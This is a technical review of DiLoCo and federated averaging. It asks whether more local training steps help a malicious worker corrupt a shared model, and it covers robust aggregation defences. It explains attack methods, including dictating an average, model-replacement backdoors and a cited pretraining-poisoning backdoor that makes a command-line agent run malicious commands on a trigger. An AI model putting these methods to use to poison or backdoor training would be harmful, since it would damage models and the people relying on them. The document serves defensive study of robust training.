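# DiLoCo and federated averaging: how local training steps change what a malicious worker can do

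## Local steps, synchronization and the dishonest worker

DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training) is a method for training one language model on several groups of machines connected only by slow links. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) presents it as a variant of federated averaging, an older procedure in which many devices train copies of a model on their own data and a server averages the results. In both methods, each participant trains its copy alone for a while and then sends in the net change. No other participant sees the training behind that change, so a dishonest participant can send a false one. Longer periods of training alone might make the false change more powerful, easier to disguise or harder to check.

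### Training one model on many machines

A language model has a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, which together form a vector θ. In training, the model receives a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts at each position which token comes next. The loss is a single number for how wrong those predictions are on a batch of text. Its gradient, g, is a vector with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter rises. To lower the loss, the optimizer moves every parameter a little way against its entry in the gradient. In the simplest optimizer, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), one step is

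θ ← θ − η g

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the move. Most developers of language models use AdamW instead, which rescales each entry by running averages of earlier gradients. The loop is the same: draw a fresh batch, compute the gradient, move, repeat.

Several workers can train a model together, where a worker is a machine, a cluster or a whole site. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) describes data-parallel training, in which every worker holds a complete copy of the model and computes a gradient on its own batch. The workers then average their gradients and all apply the same average, so their copies stay identical from one step to the next. Averaging the gradients from eight equal batches gives exactly the gradient of one batch eight times the size, so eight workers compute the same update as one machine would on the combined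 batch.

Averaging gradients at every step requires a lot of communication, because each worker has to send a vector with one entry per model parameter. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* puts a typical consumer upload speed at around 60 megabits per second. At 16 bits per entry, the gradient of a one-billion-parameter model is 16 gigabits, so a worker at that speed would need nearly four and a half minutes to send it uncompressed. One slow worker also delays all the others, since nobody can start the next step without the average. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team (2026) set out to remove this problem in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*.

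Local-update training cuts the traffic by letting the copies diverge for a time. Every worker begins a round with the same shared model, then takes H local steps on its own data without communicating. The round ends with a synchronization, in which the workers send in their changes, an average of the changes is applied to the shared model, and everyone starts the next round from the result. If each worker takes N local steps in total, there are N/H synchronizations instead of N.

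### The pseudo-gradient

Write θ for the shared parameters at the start of a round and θᵢ for the parameters of worker i after its H local steps. The worker's message is its pseudo-gradient,

Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ

which is the start minus the end. The order looks backwards, since the worker actually moved by θᵢ − θ. It makes the message behave like a gradient, which the optimizer subtracts. With n workers and an outer learning rate α, the simplest update of the shared model is

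θ′ = θ − α (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / n

If a model's single parameter starts the round at 2.0 and two workers end at 1.7 and 1.9, their pseudo-gradients are 0.3 and 0.1, which average 0.2. With α = 1, the shared parameter becomes 1.8, the average of the workers' values. Federated averaging is this case, where the new shared model is the plain average of the workers' models. DiLoCo instead uses Nesterov momentum, which carries part of the movement from earlier rounds into the current one.

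When the local optimizer is SGD, the pseudo-gradient is η times the sum of the worker's H gradients. Each gradient in that sum comes from a different point, because the worker had already moved before computing the next one. At H = 1 only one term remains, and the message is an ordinary gradient times the learning rate. Douillard and colleagues accordingly note that DiLoCo with H = 1 and SGD for the local steps is the same thing as data-parallel training with a large batch. (With AdamW the match is not exact, since each worker then rescales its gradient before the averaging and not after it.)

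When a worker takes two or more local steps (H ≥ 2), it sends only their sum, called the pseudo-gradient, and infinitely many different sequences of steps would give the same sum. Sharma, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stability of Outer Nesterov Momentum on Stochastic Pseudo-Gradients*, point out that the pseudo-gradient, as a function of the starting point, need not be the gradient of any loss. A recipient can compare a true gradient with the slope of the loss at the shared model, but there may be no corresponding slope to compare with a pseudo-gradient.

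### What a malicious worker may do

A threat model specifies what an attacker can do. In the usual one for distributed training, a Byzantine worker may send any message, whether from malice or because of a faulty chip. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) assumes that up to f of the n workers misbehave and that the server does not know which. Those workers may collude, and they can read everything that passes between the honest workers and the server. *FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the limit to each round, assuming that fewer than half of the submissions are corrupt.

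Malicious workers must make up fewer than half of the total so that the server can at least rely on the majority. Suppose instead that four of eight workers are malicious, and their updates pull the model one way while the honest workers' updates pull it another. If each group is consistent within itself, the server cannot tell from the messages which group is honest.

Few real attackers would see as much as this threat model allows. Researchers use it because a defence that survives the worst case also survives weaker attackers. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives the same reason for studying attackers with full knowledge of a system. The threat model also treats the server, or whatever does the averaging, as honest, and every worker holds the whole model. If each worker held only some of the layers, a corrupt one could damage the numbers that flow to its neighbours. *SENTINEL*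 (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) treats that as a different problem with different defences.

A dishonest worker does not have to take the prescribed H local steps. According to *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a participant controls its loss function, learning rate, batch size and amount of local training, and can replace its update outright. It could take ten times H steps, or take none and submit a made-up vector.

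NIST distinguishes model poisoning, in which a participant in federated learning sends a malicious update, from data poisoning, in which an attacker inserts or alters training examples. Boudou and colleagues make a sharper distinction. Their data poisoner follows the algorithm faithfully on a corrupt dataset chosen before training began, while their Byzantine worker can adapt every message to what it has just seen. A Byzantine worker can also train on bad text and report the result truthfully, so it can do anything a data poisoner can, but not vice versa. Usage varies, though, and *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2026) counts poisoned data among the causes of Byzantine attacks.

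Attackers also differ in what they want. Some want to ruin the model by keeping its loss high or preventing training from settling. The people running the training will notice this, even if they cannot tell who is responsible. Others want to plant a backdoor, which is harder to notice because the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger the attacker chose, and then does what the attacker wants. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) shows that corrupting 0.1% of the training text was enough to plant a backdoor in an agent that works at a computer's command line. At 4 billion parameters, the agent ran a malicious command in roughly 92% of attempts when the user's request contained the trigger, an ordinary file path. Its performance on clean inputs did not suffer, so tests of general ability would not have revealed the backdoor. A malicious worker could try to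 plant a backdoor through its updates instead of through the data.

Several malicious workers can do more together than the same number acting separately. If each also trains a copy honestly, they can pool the results as a sample of honest updates and craft a joint false update that stays close to the sample's range. *XFED* (2026) contrasts such colluders with attackers who work independently and have much less information. One person can also register as many participants, which is called a Sybil attack, so in a run that anyone may join, f counts identities rather than people.

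Payment creates a further problem in open runs. Long observes that when a project pays for contributed computing, a worker has an incentive to fake the computation and collect the reward without bearing the cost. Such a worker may harm the model without intending to.

The threat exists even when no strangers contribute machines. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four separate US regions. If each region is one worker, an intruder or disloyal employee who controls the machines in one region controls a quarter of the messages. With four workers, "fewer than half" allows only one such region.

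### Three claims about more local steps

The claim that a larger H (more local steps between synchronizations) helps the attacker combines separate claims about influence, spread and checking. We can separate them with an example in which eight workers, one of them malicious, each take 10,000 local steps.

| | H = 1 | H = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronizations in the run | 10,000 | 100 |
| Messages from each worker | 10,000 | 100 |
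| Messages from all eight workers | 80,000 | 800 |
| Local steps behind each honest message | 1 | 100 |
| Share of the run that one synchronization covers | 0.01% | 1% |

The claim about influence is that each synchronization has more influence on the run when H is larger. In the example, a worker that gets one false message accepted has tampered with 1% of the run at H = 100 and 0.01% at H = 1. That difference matters a lot if the server expels a worker after one bad message. The effect of a larger H is less clear for a worker that cheats throughout the run. It sends one in eight messages at either setting, but at H = 100 it can act and see the new shared model only 100 times, instead of 10,000.

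If the server takes a plain average and doesn't limit the size of messages, a malicious worker can push the shared model as far as it likes by sending a long enough vector, whatever the number of local steps, H. So the claim that local steps change what a malicious worker can do is meaningful only where something limits the attacker, such as a cap on vector length or the risk of detection. Experiments need to test whether that limit loosens as H grows, and whether one large push does more lasting harm than a hundred small ones with honest steps in between.

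Spread is how far apart the honest workers' updates lie. These updates differ because each worker samples different batches (gradient noise) and because the workers' data may differ in kind (heterogeneity). With more local steps, the workers' copies of the model also move to different parameter values and compute their gradients there, which is called client drift. The claim is that honest updates therefore lie further apart at larger H, and that a false update can go undetected among them.

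The link between spread and safety can be made exact. A robust aggregation rule replaces the average with something less sensitive to outliers, such as a median. Boudou and colleagues call a rule F robust if, whatever the malicious workers send,

‖F(Δ₁, …, Δₙ) − Δ̄‖² ≤ κ S

Here Δ̄ is the average of the honest updates, S is their variance in the direction in which they vary most, and κ is a constant that depends on the rule and the number of malicious workers it must withstand. The left side is the squared error that the attack causes. If the honest updates spread twice as far, S quadruples and the bound on the error doubles.

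Even so, "further apart" can refer to absolute distance or to distance relative to the updates' length. If the gradient hardly changes over 100 steps and the noise in each step is independent, the part of the update that all workers share grows a hundredfold, while the noise grows only tenfold. The updates end up further apart in absolute distance but closer together relative to their length. Differences that come from the workers' data need not cancel as this noise does. Updates can also differ only in length. Sun and colleagues study a scheme that deliberately gives more weight to participants with a high loss. Honest updates in this scheme vary widely in size, so size alone cannot distinguish an honest participant with a high loss from an attacker who has scaled up a message.

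The claim about checking is that a message becomes harder to verify when it sums up H unseen steps. At H = 1, a checker with the shared model and the worker's batch can repeat one gradient computation and compare the results. At H = 100, the checker needs all 100 batches in the right order and the worker's optimizer state, and must repeat all 100 steps before it can compare anything. It cannot test step 37 alone unless the worker saved a copy of its model at that point.

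The compute needed to repeat all the training does not depend on H, since each worker takes 10,000 steps in either case. Dolatabadi and colleagues note that full duplication guarantees detection but cuts training throughput. H does change the smallest piece that a checker can inspect. Long's ideal is a proof sent with the message that is much smaller than the message and takes little compute to produce and check compared with the training it verifies.

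Within a single system, a malicious worker's influence, the spread of honest updates and the difficulty of checking them need not change together. If all eight workers draw large batches from the same shuffled text, honest updates may lie close together even at H = 100. A crude false update then stands out, even though nobody can reconstruct how any update was computed. If the server instead limits every message to a fixed maximum length, the same at every H, and uses plain averaging, the malicious worker's maximum direct influence over the whole run falls by a factor of 100 when H goes from 1 to 100. This holds however widely the honest updates spread. If a trusted machine repeats each worker's steps exactly, disagreement among honest workers doesn't help a cheat hide, because the checker compares each message with the correct result for that worker's data. This check requires running the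 entire training a second time.

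## 2010 to 2020: from averaging models to federated averaging and pseudo-gradients

Researchers were training copies of a model separately and then averaging them before federated learning existed. At first, the machines synchronized only once, at the end of training. Over the following decade, researchers added repeated rounds of averaging, momentum and training on private data. DiLoCo combines parts of most of these schemes.

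### Averaging once and averaging repeatedly

In *Distributed Training Strategies for the Structured Perceptron*, McDonald, Hall and Mann (2010) describe parameter mixing, which they credit to a 2009 paper by Mann and others. The developer splits the training data into shards, trains a separate model on each shard to completion, and takes a weighted average of the parameters. The parameters are averaged only once, so H is the length of the whole run and the machines hardly need a network.

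But the average of several good models can be a bad model. McDonald and colleagues proved this for the perceptron, a simple classifier that adjusts its weights whenever it misclassifies an example. They constructed four training examples, split into two shards of two. One perceptron can classify all four correctly, and a perceptron trained on either shard classifies both of that shard's examples correctly. But no weighted average of the two separately trained perceptrons classifies all four correctly.

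Their remedy was to mix repeatedly. Each machine makes one pass over its shard, the system averages the weights, and every machine starts its next pass from the average. DiLoCo still uses this basic loop. They proved that repeated mixing finds weights that classify every example correctly, if such weights exist. They also tested it on finding the names of people, organizations and places in sentences, with ten shards. Repeated mixing scored 87.9 on the F-measure (which combines precision and recall), against 85.8 for a perceptron trained on all the data in sequence. Mixing only once, at the end, did worse than sequential training.

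Also in 2010, Zinkevich, Weimer and colleagues analysed the one-shot version with SGD on each machine in *Parallelized Stochastic Gradient Descent*. They assumed convex losses, which have no misleading local minima. Averaging reduces random error, which differs between copies, but not bias, the error that all copies share. If every machine starts from the same point and stops too early, every copy falls short in the same direction, and so does the average. In tests on about three million examples from an email system, going from one machine to ten helped far more than going from ten to a hundred.

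With one-shot averaging, a malicious worker's false model goes directly into the final average, and honest workers have no later round in which to repair the damage by further training. Repeated averaging gives them later rounds, but it also lets the attacker send a new false model in each one.

### Momentum on the averaged change

Plain averaging gets worse as the number of workers grows. Chen and Huo (2016) explain in *Scalable Training of Deep Learning Machines by Incremental Block Training* that this happens because averaging divides each batch's contribution to the shared model by the number of workers. A developer has to raise the local learning rate to compensate, which also amplifies the noise in every worker's steps.

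Their method, blockwise model-update filtering (BMUF), leaves the local learning rate alone and adds momentum at the synchronization. Let G be the average of the workers' models minus the model they started from, which is the average pseudo-gradient with its sign reversed. The server keeps a running vector v and computes

v ← μ v + ζ G

θ ← θ + v

where μ is the "block momentum" and ζ the "block learning rate". Setting μ = 0 and ζ = 1 gives plain averaging. In the Nesterov variant, workers begin the next round at θ + μ v, the point to which momentum alone would carry the model. Chen and Huo remark that G plays the role of a negative gradient, so the idea behind the pseudo-gradient was already in use in 2016.

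Because of the momentum, a change G moves the model by ζG in its own round, μζG in the next, μ²ζG in the one after, and so on, for a total of ζG/(1 − μ). With eight workers, Chen and Huo set μ = 0.9 and ζ = 1, so each averaged change eventually moves the model by ten times its size, which slightly more than offsets the division by eight. With 64 workers, they raised μ to 0.986. The same arithmetic applies to a false update, which keeps moving the model for many rounds after the server accepts it.

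BMUF was tested on speech recognition with 1,860 hours of recorded telephone conversation. A network trained on a single GPU got 14.0% of words wrong on one standard test. Plain averaging raised the error to 14.2%, 14.8% and 15.5% with 8, 16 and 32 GPUs. BMUF with Nesterov block momentum lowered it to 13.3%, 13.4% and 13.4% with the same numbers of GPUs. With 64 GPUs the error was 13.6%, and training ran 56 times as fast as on one.

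Chen and Huo used Nesterov momentum as an outer optimizer in 2016, in a method they called blockwise model-update filtering (BMUF), although Douillard and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, only FedMom (2020) had done so before DiLoCo. *A Random Gossip BMUF Process for Neural Language Modeling* (2019) included BMUF with Nesterov block momentum among its methods for training language models on WikiText-103, where training on eight GPUs was about 5.5 times as fast as on one. *Parallelizing Adam Optimizer with Blockwise Model-Update Filtering* (2020) replaced SGD with Adam, from which AdamW derives, for the local steps, so DiLoCo's pairing of an Adam-type inner optimizer with outer momentum also had a precedent.

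### Federated averaging

All of these systems ran on a company's own machines. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, wanted to train on data that stays on people's phones. Phones differ from a cluster in several ways: each holds little data, one user's data looks unlike another's, uploads run at 1 MB/s or less, and a phone may join only a few rounds a day. Computing, by comparison, is almost free. McMahan and colleagues therefore spent more local computing to save rounds, with an algorithm they called Federated Averaging, or FedAvg:

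1. The server picks a random fraction C of the clients and sends them the current model.
2. Each chosen client splits its data into batches of size B and makes E passes over them, taking one SGD step per batch.
3. The clients send back their models, and the server averages them, weighting each by the client's number of training examples.

A client with n examples takes H = E × n / B local steps. With 600 examples, batches of B = 10 and E = 5 passes, H is 300. If a client treats all its data as one batch and makes one pass, H is 1.

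Averaging can fail badly for perceptrons, but it can work for neural networks that start from the same parameters. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten digits, each network on its own sample of images. The average of the two networks had a lower loss on the full training set than either network alone when they had started from the same parameters, but it was bad when they had started from different random ones. FedAvg gets this benefit by sending every chosen client the same model at the start of each round, and DiLoCo does the same.

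The main experiments measured how many rounds of training it took to reach a target accuracy. The table shows the results for a digit classifier with 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. In one version, the experimenters shuffled the images before dividing them among the clients. In the other, they sorted the images by digit first, so most clients had only two of the ten digits.

| Local steps per round (H) | Rounds, shuffled data | Rounds, sorted data |
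|---|---|---|
| 1 | 626 | 483 |
| 5 | 179 | 1,000 |
| 60 (one pass, batches of 10) | 34 | 350 |
| 300 | 20 | 229 |
| 1,200 | 18 | 173 |

On shuffled data, local steps cut the number of rounds by a factor of 35. On sorted data the best reduction was a factor of 2.8, and five local steps needed more rounds than one. The comparison does not isolate the effect of H, because the top two rows use all 600 of a client's images in every step and the others use ten. Going from 60 local steps to 1,200 takes twenty times as much computing per round but saves only about half the rounds.

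Local training sometimes helped more when clients' data differed. McMahan and colleagues also trained a model on the lines of Shakespeare's plays. With one client per speaking role, local training cut the number of rounds from 3,906 to 41, compared with a drop from 2,488 to 192 when the lines were shuffled across clients. They suspect that the roles with a lot of text made long local training useful. On a larger next-word task, with posts from over 500,000 authors, FedAvg took 35 rounds to reach an accuracy that took 820 rounds at H = 1. Across the experiments, they report that FedAvg needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds. But when clients made very many passes over their data per round on the Shakespeare task, training could stall or diverge.

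The paper mentions clients that send corrupted updates, but only as a practical issue outside its scope. Researchers began publishing attacks soon afterwards. A malicious client can also exploit the weighting in step 3. The server never sees the data, so it cannot count a client's examples, and a client that overstates the number gets more weight in the average. DiLoCo keeps this weighting when workers' shards contain different kinds of data, and otherwise weights all workers equally. It drops the random choice of clients because its few clusters can all take part in every round.

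### How rarely workers can synchronize

Stich (2018), in *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little*, supplied a proof to go with the experiments. "Local SGD" is FedAvg's loop with every worker drawing from the same data. Stich assumed a smooth and strongly convex loss, K workers, batches of size b and T steps per worker. Under those conditions the error shrinks in proportion to 1/(KbT), just as it does when workers synchronize at every step, as long as H is at most of the order of

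√(T / (Kb))

For a million steps, ten workers and batches of ten, this limit is about 100, leaving out constants that could change the figure considerably. Workers can synchronize less often in longer runs, but must do so more often when there are more of them. Neural networks have non-convex losses, for which Stich cites a stricter limit by Yu and colleagues, on the order of T^(1/4) / K^(3/4), or about 6 in the same example.

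The proof works by showing that the workers' copies stay close together. Stich bounds their average squared distance from the mean copy by

4 η² G² H²

where η is the learning rate and G here is a limit on the size of a gradient. The bound on the distance itself therefore doubles when H doubles. It is a ceiling, though, and honest workers with the same data may stay well below it, because much of the independent noise in their steps cancels. The ceiling would still matter to a defender who used it as a cut-off and rejected every update further from the mean. At a fixed learning rate, the cut-off at H = 100 would admit false updates ten times as far out as the cut-off at H = 10.

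H can change during training. In *Don't Use Large Mini-Batches, Use Local SGD*, Lin, Patel and colleagues (2018) used 16 workers to train an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The classifier reached 92.48% accuracy on new images with H = 1 and 92.57% with H = 2. With H = 8 it reached only 91.2%, but it reached that accuracy 2.59 times as fast. With H = 16, training could run into trouble early on. In their "post-local SGD", workers therefore synchronize at every step until the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, halfway through training, and then switch to H = 16. This method reached about 93%.

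McMahan and colleagues had suggested the opposite, doing less local work late in training. Differences in how the data were distributed probably explain much of the disagreement. Lin and colleagues reshuffled the images among all workers after every pass, so no worker's updates were consistently biased toward its own data. McMahan and colleagues' clients kept their own data throughout, and the models of such clients continue to diverge during local training even when the shared model is nearly finished. DiLoCo's main experiments also began from a model trained in the ordinary way, as in post-local SGD, although Douillard and colleagues found that starting from random parameters worsened the results only slightly.

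### Client drift

An example with two workers and a single parameter x shows how client drift pulls the shared model away from the common optimum. Worker 1 has the loss ½x², with its minimum at x = 0, and worker 2 has the loss 2(x − 1)², with its minimum at x = 1. The common optimum, where the average of the two losses is lowest, is x = 0.8. It is nearer to worker 2's optimum because worker 2's loss is steeper.

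Both workers use SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 and exact gradients. Worker 1's gradient is x, so each step multiplies its x by 0.9. Worker 2's gradient is 4(x − 1), so each step multiplies its distance from 1 by 0.6. Suppose the shared model starts at the common optimum, 0.8. After one local step (H = 1), worker 1 is at 0.72 and worker 2 is at 0.88. Their pseudo-gradients, 0.08 and −0.08, cancel, so the shared model stays at 0.8.

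At H = 10, worker 1 ends at 0.8 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.279 and worker 2 at 1 − 0.2 × 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.999. The pseudo-gradients are now about 0.521 and −0.199. They no longer cancel, so averaging moves the model from the optimum at 0.8 to 0.639. Further rounds take it to about 0.604, where the pseudo-gradients cancel again.

| H | Worker 1's update from 0.8 | Worker 2's update from 0.8 | Gap between them | Where averaging settles |
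|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.080 | −0.080 | 0.160 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.152 | −0.128 | 0.280 | 0.771 |
| 5 | 0.328 | −0.184 | 0.512 | 0.693 |
| 10 | 0.521 | −0.199 | 0.720 | 0.604 |
| 100 | 0.800 | −0.200 | 1.000 | 0.500 |

The settling point shifts because worker 2 has almost reached its own optimum after five steps, while worker 1 keeps moving. With enough local steps, each worker returns its own optimum, and the shared model ends at the midpoint between the two optima, however steep either loss is.

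The gap between the honest workers' updates also grows with H, from 0.16 at H = 1 to 0.72 at H = 10. Suppose a third, malicious worker joins and keeps its update between the two honest ones to avoid standing out. It can send anything from −0.08 to 0.08 at H = 1, and anything from −0.199 to 0.521 at H = 10. But it sends only one update at H = 10 for every ten at H = 1. If the shared model stays near 0.8, the ten updates at H = 1 have a combined range of 1.6, more than twice the 0.72 of the single update at H = 10. In this example, the larger H therefore gives the attacker a wider range in each round but a smaller combined range over the run.

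The workers' updates differ here only because their objectives differ. With the same loss and exact gradients, their updates would be identical at every H. The learning rate also matters. With ten local steps at a rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the gap is about 0.144, slightly less than for one step at 0.1, and the model settles at 0.778.

SCAFFOLD, which Karimireddy and colleagues proposed in 2019, corrects the drift with control variates, which are stored estimates of gradients. Each worker keeps an estimate cᵢ of its own gradient, and the server keeps the average c of all the workers' estimates. A local step becomes

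θᵢ ← θᵢ − η (gᵢ − cᵢ + c)

which subtracts the worker's private pull and adds the group's. At x = 0.8 the gradients in the example are 0.8 and −0.8, so accurate estimates would be c₁ = 0.8, c₂ = −0.8 and c = 0. Worker 1's corrected gradient is then x − 0.8 and worker 2's is 4(x − 0.8). Both are zero at the common optimum, so neither worker leaves it, whatever H is.

*Adaptive Federated Optimization* (Reddi, Charles and colleagues, 2020) states that SCAFFOLD's convergence rate does not depend on how much the clients' data differ. But clients must store their estimates between rounds, which is impractical for phones that may take part only once. DiLoCo's clusters could store them, but DiLoCo does not use control variates. The correction would also give a malicious worker another value to falsify, because its reported estimate becomes part of c, which every honest worker uses in its steps.

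### The averaged change as a gradient

Reddi and colleagues turned the earlier schemes into a general framework, FedOpt. Each client runs a client optimizer for a number of local steps, and the server averages the pseudo-gradients and feeds the result to a server optimizer as if it were a gradient. FedAvg and BMUF are both special cases, and the server can use any other optimizer that takes a gradient as its input. One of their new methods, FedAdam, uses Adam on the server. With Δ̄ for the average pseudo-gradient, it computes

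m ← β₁ m + (1 − β₁) Δ̄

v ← β₂ v + (1 − β₂) Δ̄²

θ ← θ − α m / (√v + τ)

separately for each parameter. Here m is a running average of the changes, v a running average of their squares, and τ a small constant that keeps the division under control. Parameters whose changes have recently been large take smaller steps relative to those changes. Only the server stores m and v, so phones need no extra memory and send no extra data.

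It was not obvious that this would work, because a pseudo-gradient need not be the gradient of any loss. Reddi and colleagues proved that it does, for Adam and two related server optimizers, assuming smooth losses and bounded gradients. In their bound, more local steps save rounds as long as H is at most of the order of

T σ² / ζ²

where T is now the number of rounds, σ² the gradient noise and ζ² the heterogeneity. Workers with similar data can take many local steps, and workers with very different data can take few.

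The guarantee requires the local learning rate to shrink in proportion to 1/H, so ten times as many steps cover roughly the same distance, as in the example with a rate of 0.01. Raising H without lowering the learning rate produces longer updates and more drift than the theorem covers. Reddi and colleagues add that the server's learning rate cannot make up for this, because client drift persists unless the clients' own rate decays. In the two-worker example, the model settles where the average pseudo-gradient is zero, and changing the server's rate or adding momentum does not move that point.

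Other researchers worked on the outer step at about the same time. In Lookahead (Zhang and colleagues, 2019), a single worker takes several steps, then moves a saved copy of the model part of the way towards its new model. SlowMo (Wang and colleagues, 2020) adds momentum to the outer step of local SGD, and FedMom (Huo and colleagues, 2020) uses Nesterov momentum for the outer step. Douillard and colleagues note that FedMom's language-modelling test was small, with a one-layer network, two workers and a synchronization every 20 steps.

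Like FedOpt, DiLoCo uses two optimizers, but it runs the adaptive one on the workers instead of the server. In FedAdam, the clients use SGD and the server uses Adam. In DiLoCo, the workers use AdamW and the outer step uses Nesterov momentum. Douillard and colleagues tried Adam for the outer step and found it unstable, and plain averaging also did poorly. Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* that DiLoCo's workers also keep their inner optimizer's running averages between rounds, whereas standard FedOpt resets them. Two honest workers could therefore start a round from the same model, train on the same batches and still send different updates, because their earlier rounds differed.

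*Smoothing DiLoCo with Primal Averaging for Faster Training of LLMs* (Defazio, Mishchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes DiLoCo as Lookahead with Nesterov momentum on the outer step, and calls the reasons for its success poorly understood. Even with one worker, and so nothing to average, DiLoCo reached AdamW's final loss in up to 6.32% fewer steps on a model with 160 million parameters.

Before DiLoCo, the evidence on local steps in large-scale training was discouraging. Ortiz and colleagues (2021) trained the image classifiers ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 on ImageNet and concluded that "local SGD encounters challenges at scale". Douillard and colleagues report that, in those experiments, accuracy on new images fell already at H = 8 with 16 or more workers and no initial period of ordinary training. Most work at the time kept H at 20 or below, so few researchers had reason to ask what an attacker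 could hide in several hundred unseen steps. DiLoCo later trained language models with H in the hundreds, though Horoi and colleagues still find that its results worsen as H or the number of workers grows.

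## 2017 to 2020: the first attacks on averaged updates

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single Byzantine worker can dictate the result of an average. Over the next three years, researchers proposed rules to replace the average, then found attacks that defeated most of them. They worked with small models, mostly image classifiers, and the word predictor in the best-known attack had only 10 million parameters, so their experiments are a better guide to how the attacks work than to how much damage each would do to a large language model.

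### How one worker controls an average

Suppose the server averages n updates, and worker n wants the average to be some vector U. It sends

Δₙ = n U − (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ₋₁)

The n updates now add up to nU, so their average is U. A weighted average is no safer, because the attacker can divide by its own weight if that weight is not zero. The same algebra applies to gradients and pseudo-gradients.

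Averaging is also vulnerable in systems without a server, where each worker averages its model directly with those of its neighbours in a network. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed in *Byzantine-resilient Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent* that one malicious worker can steer even workers it has no direct link to. If every worker has three neighbours, each averaging step divides a false change by four, so an attacker two links away from its target multiplies the change by 16 before sending it.

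### Four rules that limit a false update

No weighted average tolerates even one Byzantine worker, so a defence needs some other rule. For example, if four honest workers send 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8 for a single parameter, their values sum to 1.6 and average 0.4. A fifth worker can make the overall average −10 by sending 5 × (−10) − 1.6 = −51.6.

| Rule | What the server does with the five values | Result |
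|---|---|---|
| Average | Adds them and divides by five | −10 |
| Median | Takes the middle value | 0.3 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and the lowest, averages the other three | 0.267 |
| Krum | Takes the value whose nearest neighbours are closest | 0.3 |
| Norm bounding, with a limit of 1 | Shrinks −51.6 to −1, then averages | 0.12 |

Every rule except the average returns a value between 0.1 and 0.3, below the honest average of 0.4. The size of the false value hardly affects these results. For example, the median would still be 0.3 if the attacker sent −1,000,000.

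With more than one parameter, the server applies the median or the trimmed mean to each parameter separately. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analysed both rules. The trimmed mean drops a fixed fraction of the values at each end, so unlike the median, it requires a known upper limit on the share of Byzantine workers. The paper tested both rules on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using 40 machines. Two of them trained on false labels (0 became 9, 1 became 8, and so on), which lowered the accuracy of a simple classifier from 88.0% to 76.8% when the server used a plain average. Under the same attack, accuracy was 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean.

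Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, treats each update as a single vector. For every update, the server finds the n − f − 2 other updates closest to it, where n is the number of workers and f is the number of Byzantine workers the rule must withstand, and adds up the squared distances. It then applies only the update with the lowest total. The server counts only the nearest neighbours because two attackers could defeat a rule that added up the distances to all the other updates. One would send a vector far away, which moves the centre of the whole group, and the other would send exactly that centre, which would have the lowest total.

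Norm bounding, also called clipping, keeps the average but limits the length of each update to some S:

Δᵢ ← Δᵢ × min(1, S / ‖Δᵢ‖)

A single worker can then move the average by at most S/n, though in any direction it likes.

The guarantees for these rules depend on how well the honest workers agree. Blanchard and colleagues proved that Krum's choice points roughly the right way on average if the true gradient is longer than c times the noise, meaning the typical distance between an honest gradient and the true one. The factor c depends on n and f. With 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, the true gradient must be about 11 times as long as the noise. Making the batch 100 times as large makes the noise ten times smaller, so the condition is easier to meet. But near an optimum the true gradient shrinks towards zero while the noise remains, and the condition fails. Blanchard and colleagues therefore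 prove only that training reaches a region where the gradient is small compared with the noise.

Conditions of this kind became standard. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes its version, the variance-to-norm condition, as the most widely used tool for proving that a rule is robust. It also shows that no rule can satisfy the condition throughout training if honest workers add random noise to their gradients to protect their data.

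Yin and colleagues proved that under any rule, even with unlimited communication, the final model's error is at least of the order of the Byzantine share of workers multiplied by the random error in one honest worker's own estimate. More data per worker can reduce this part of the error. The ordinary error from limited data is added to it.

Yin and colleagues also analysed one-shot training, in which the server takes the median of the finished models instead of their average. For strongly convex quadratic losses, they proved that the error shrinks with the amount of data and grows with the Byzantine share at the same rates as when the machines send a gradient at every step, so synchronizing only once reduces robustness by at most a constant factor. This setting is favourable because all the machines draw their data from the same distribution, so their local optima differ only by chance.

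### Model replacement

An attacker who wants to dictate the average exactly has to know the other workers' updates. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, found that an attacker planting a backdoor can manage without them. The attacker starts from the shared model θ and trains it into a backdoored model X. Its true pseudo-gradient is θ − X, which averaging over n workers would shrink to 1/n of its length. So it multiplies by n first:

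Δₙ = n (θ − X)

With plain averaging, the new shared model is

θ′ = X − (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ₋₁) / n

Late in training, the honest updates mostly cancel because what is left in them comes from the peculiarities of each worker's data. The last term is then small, so the shared model becomes almost exactly X. Bagdasaryan and colleagues called this model replacement.

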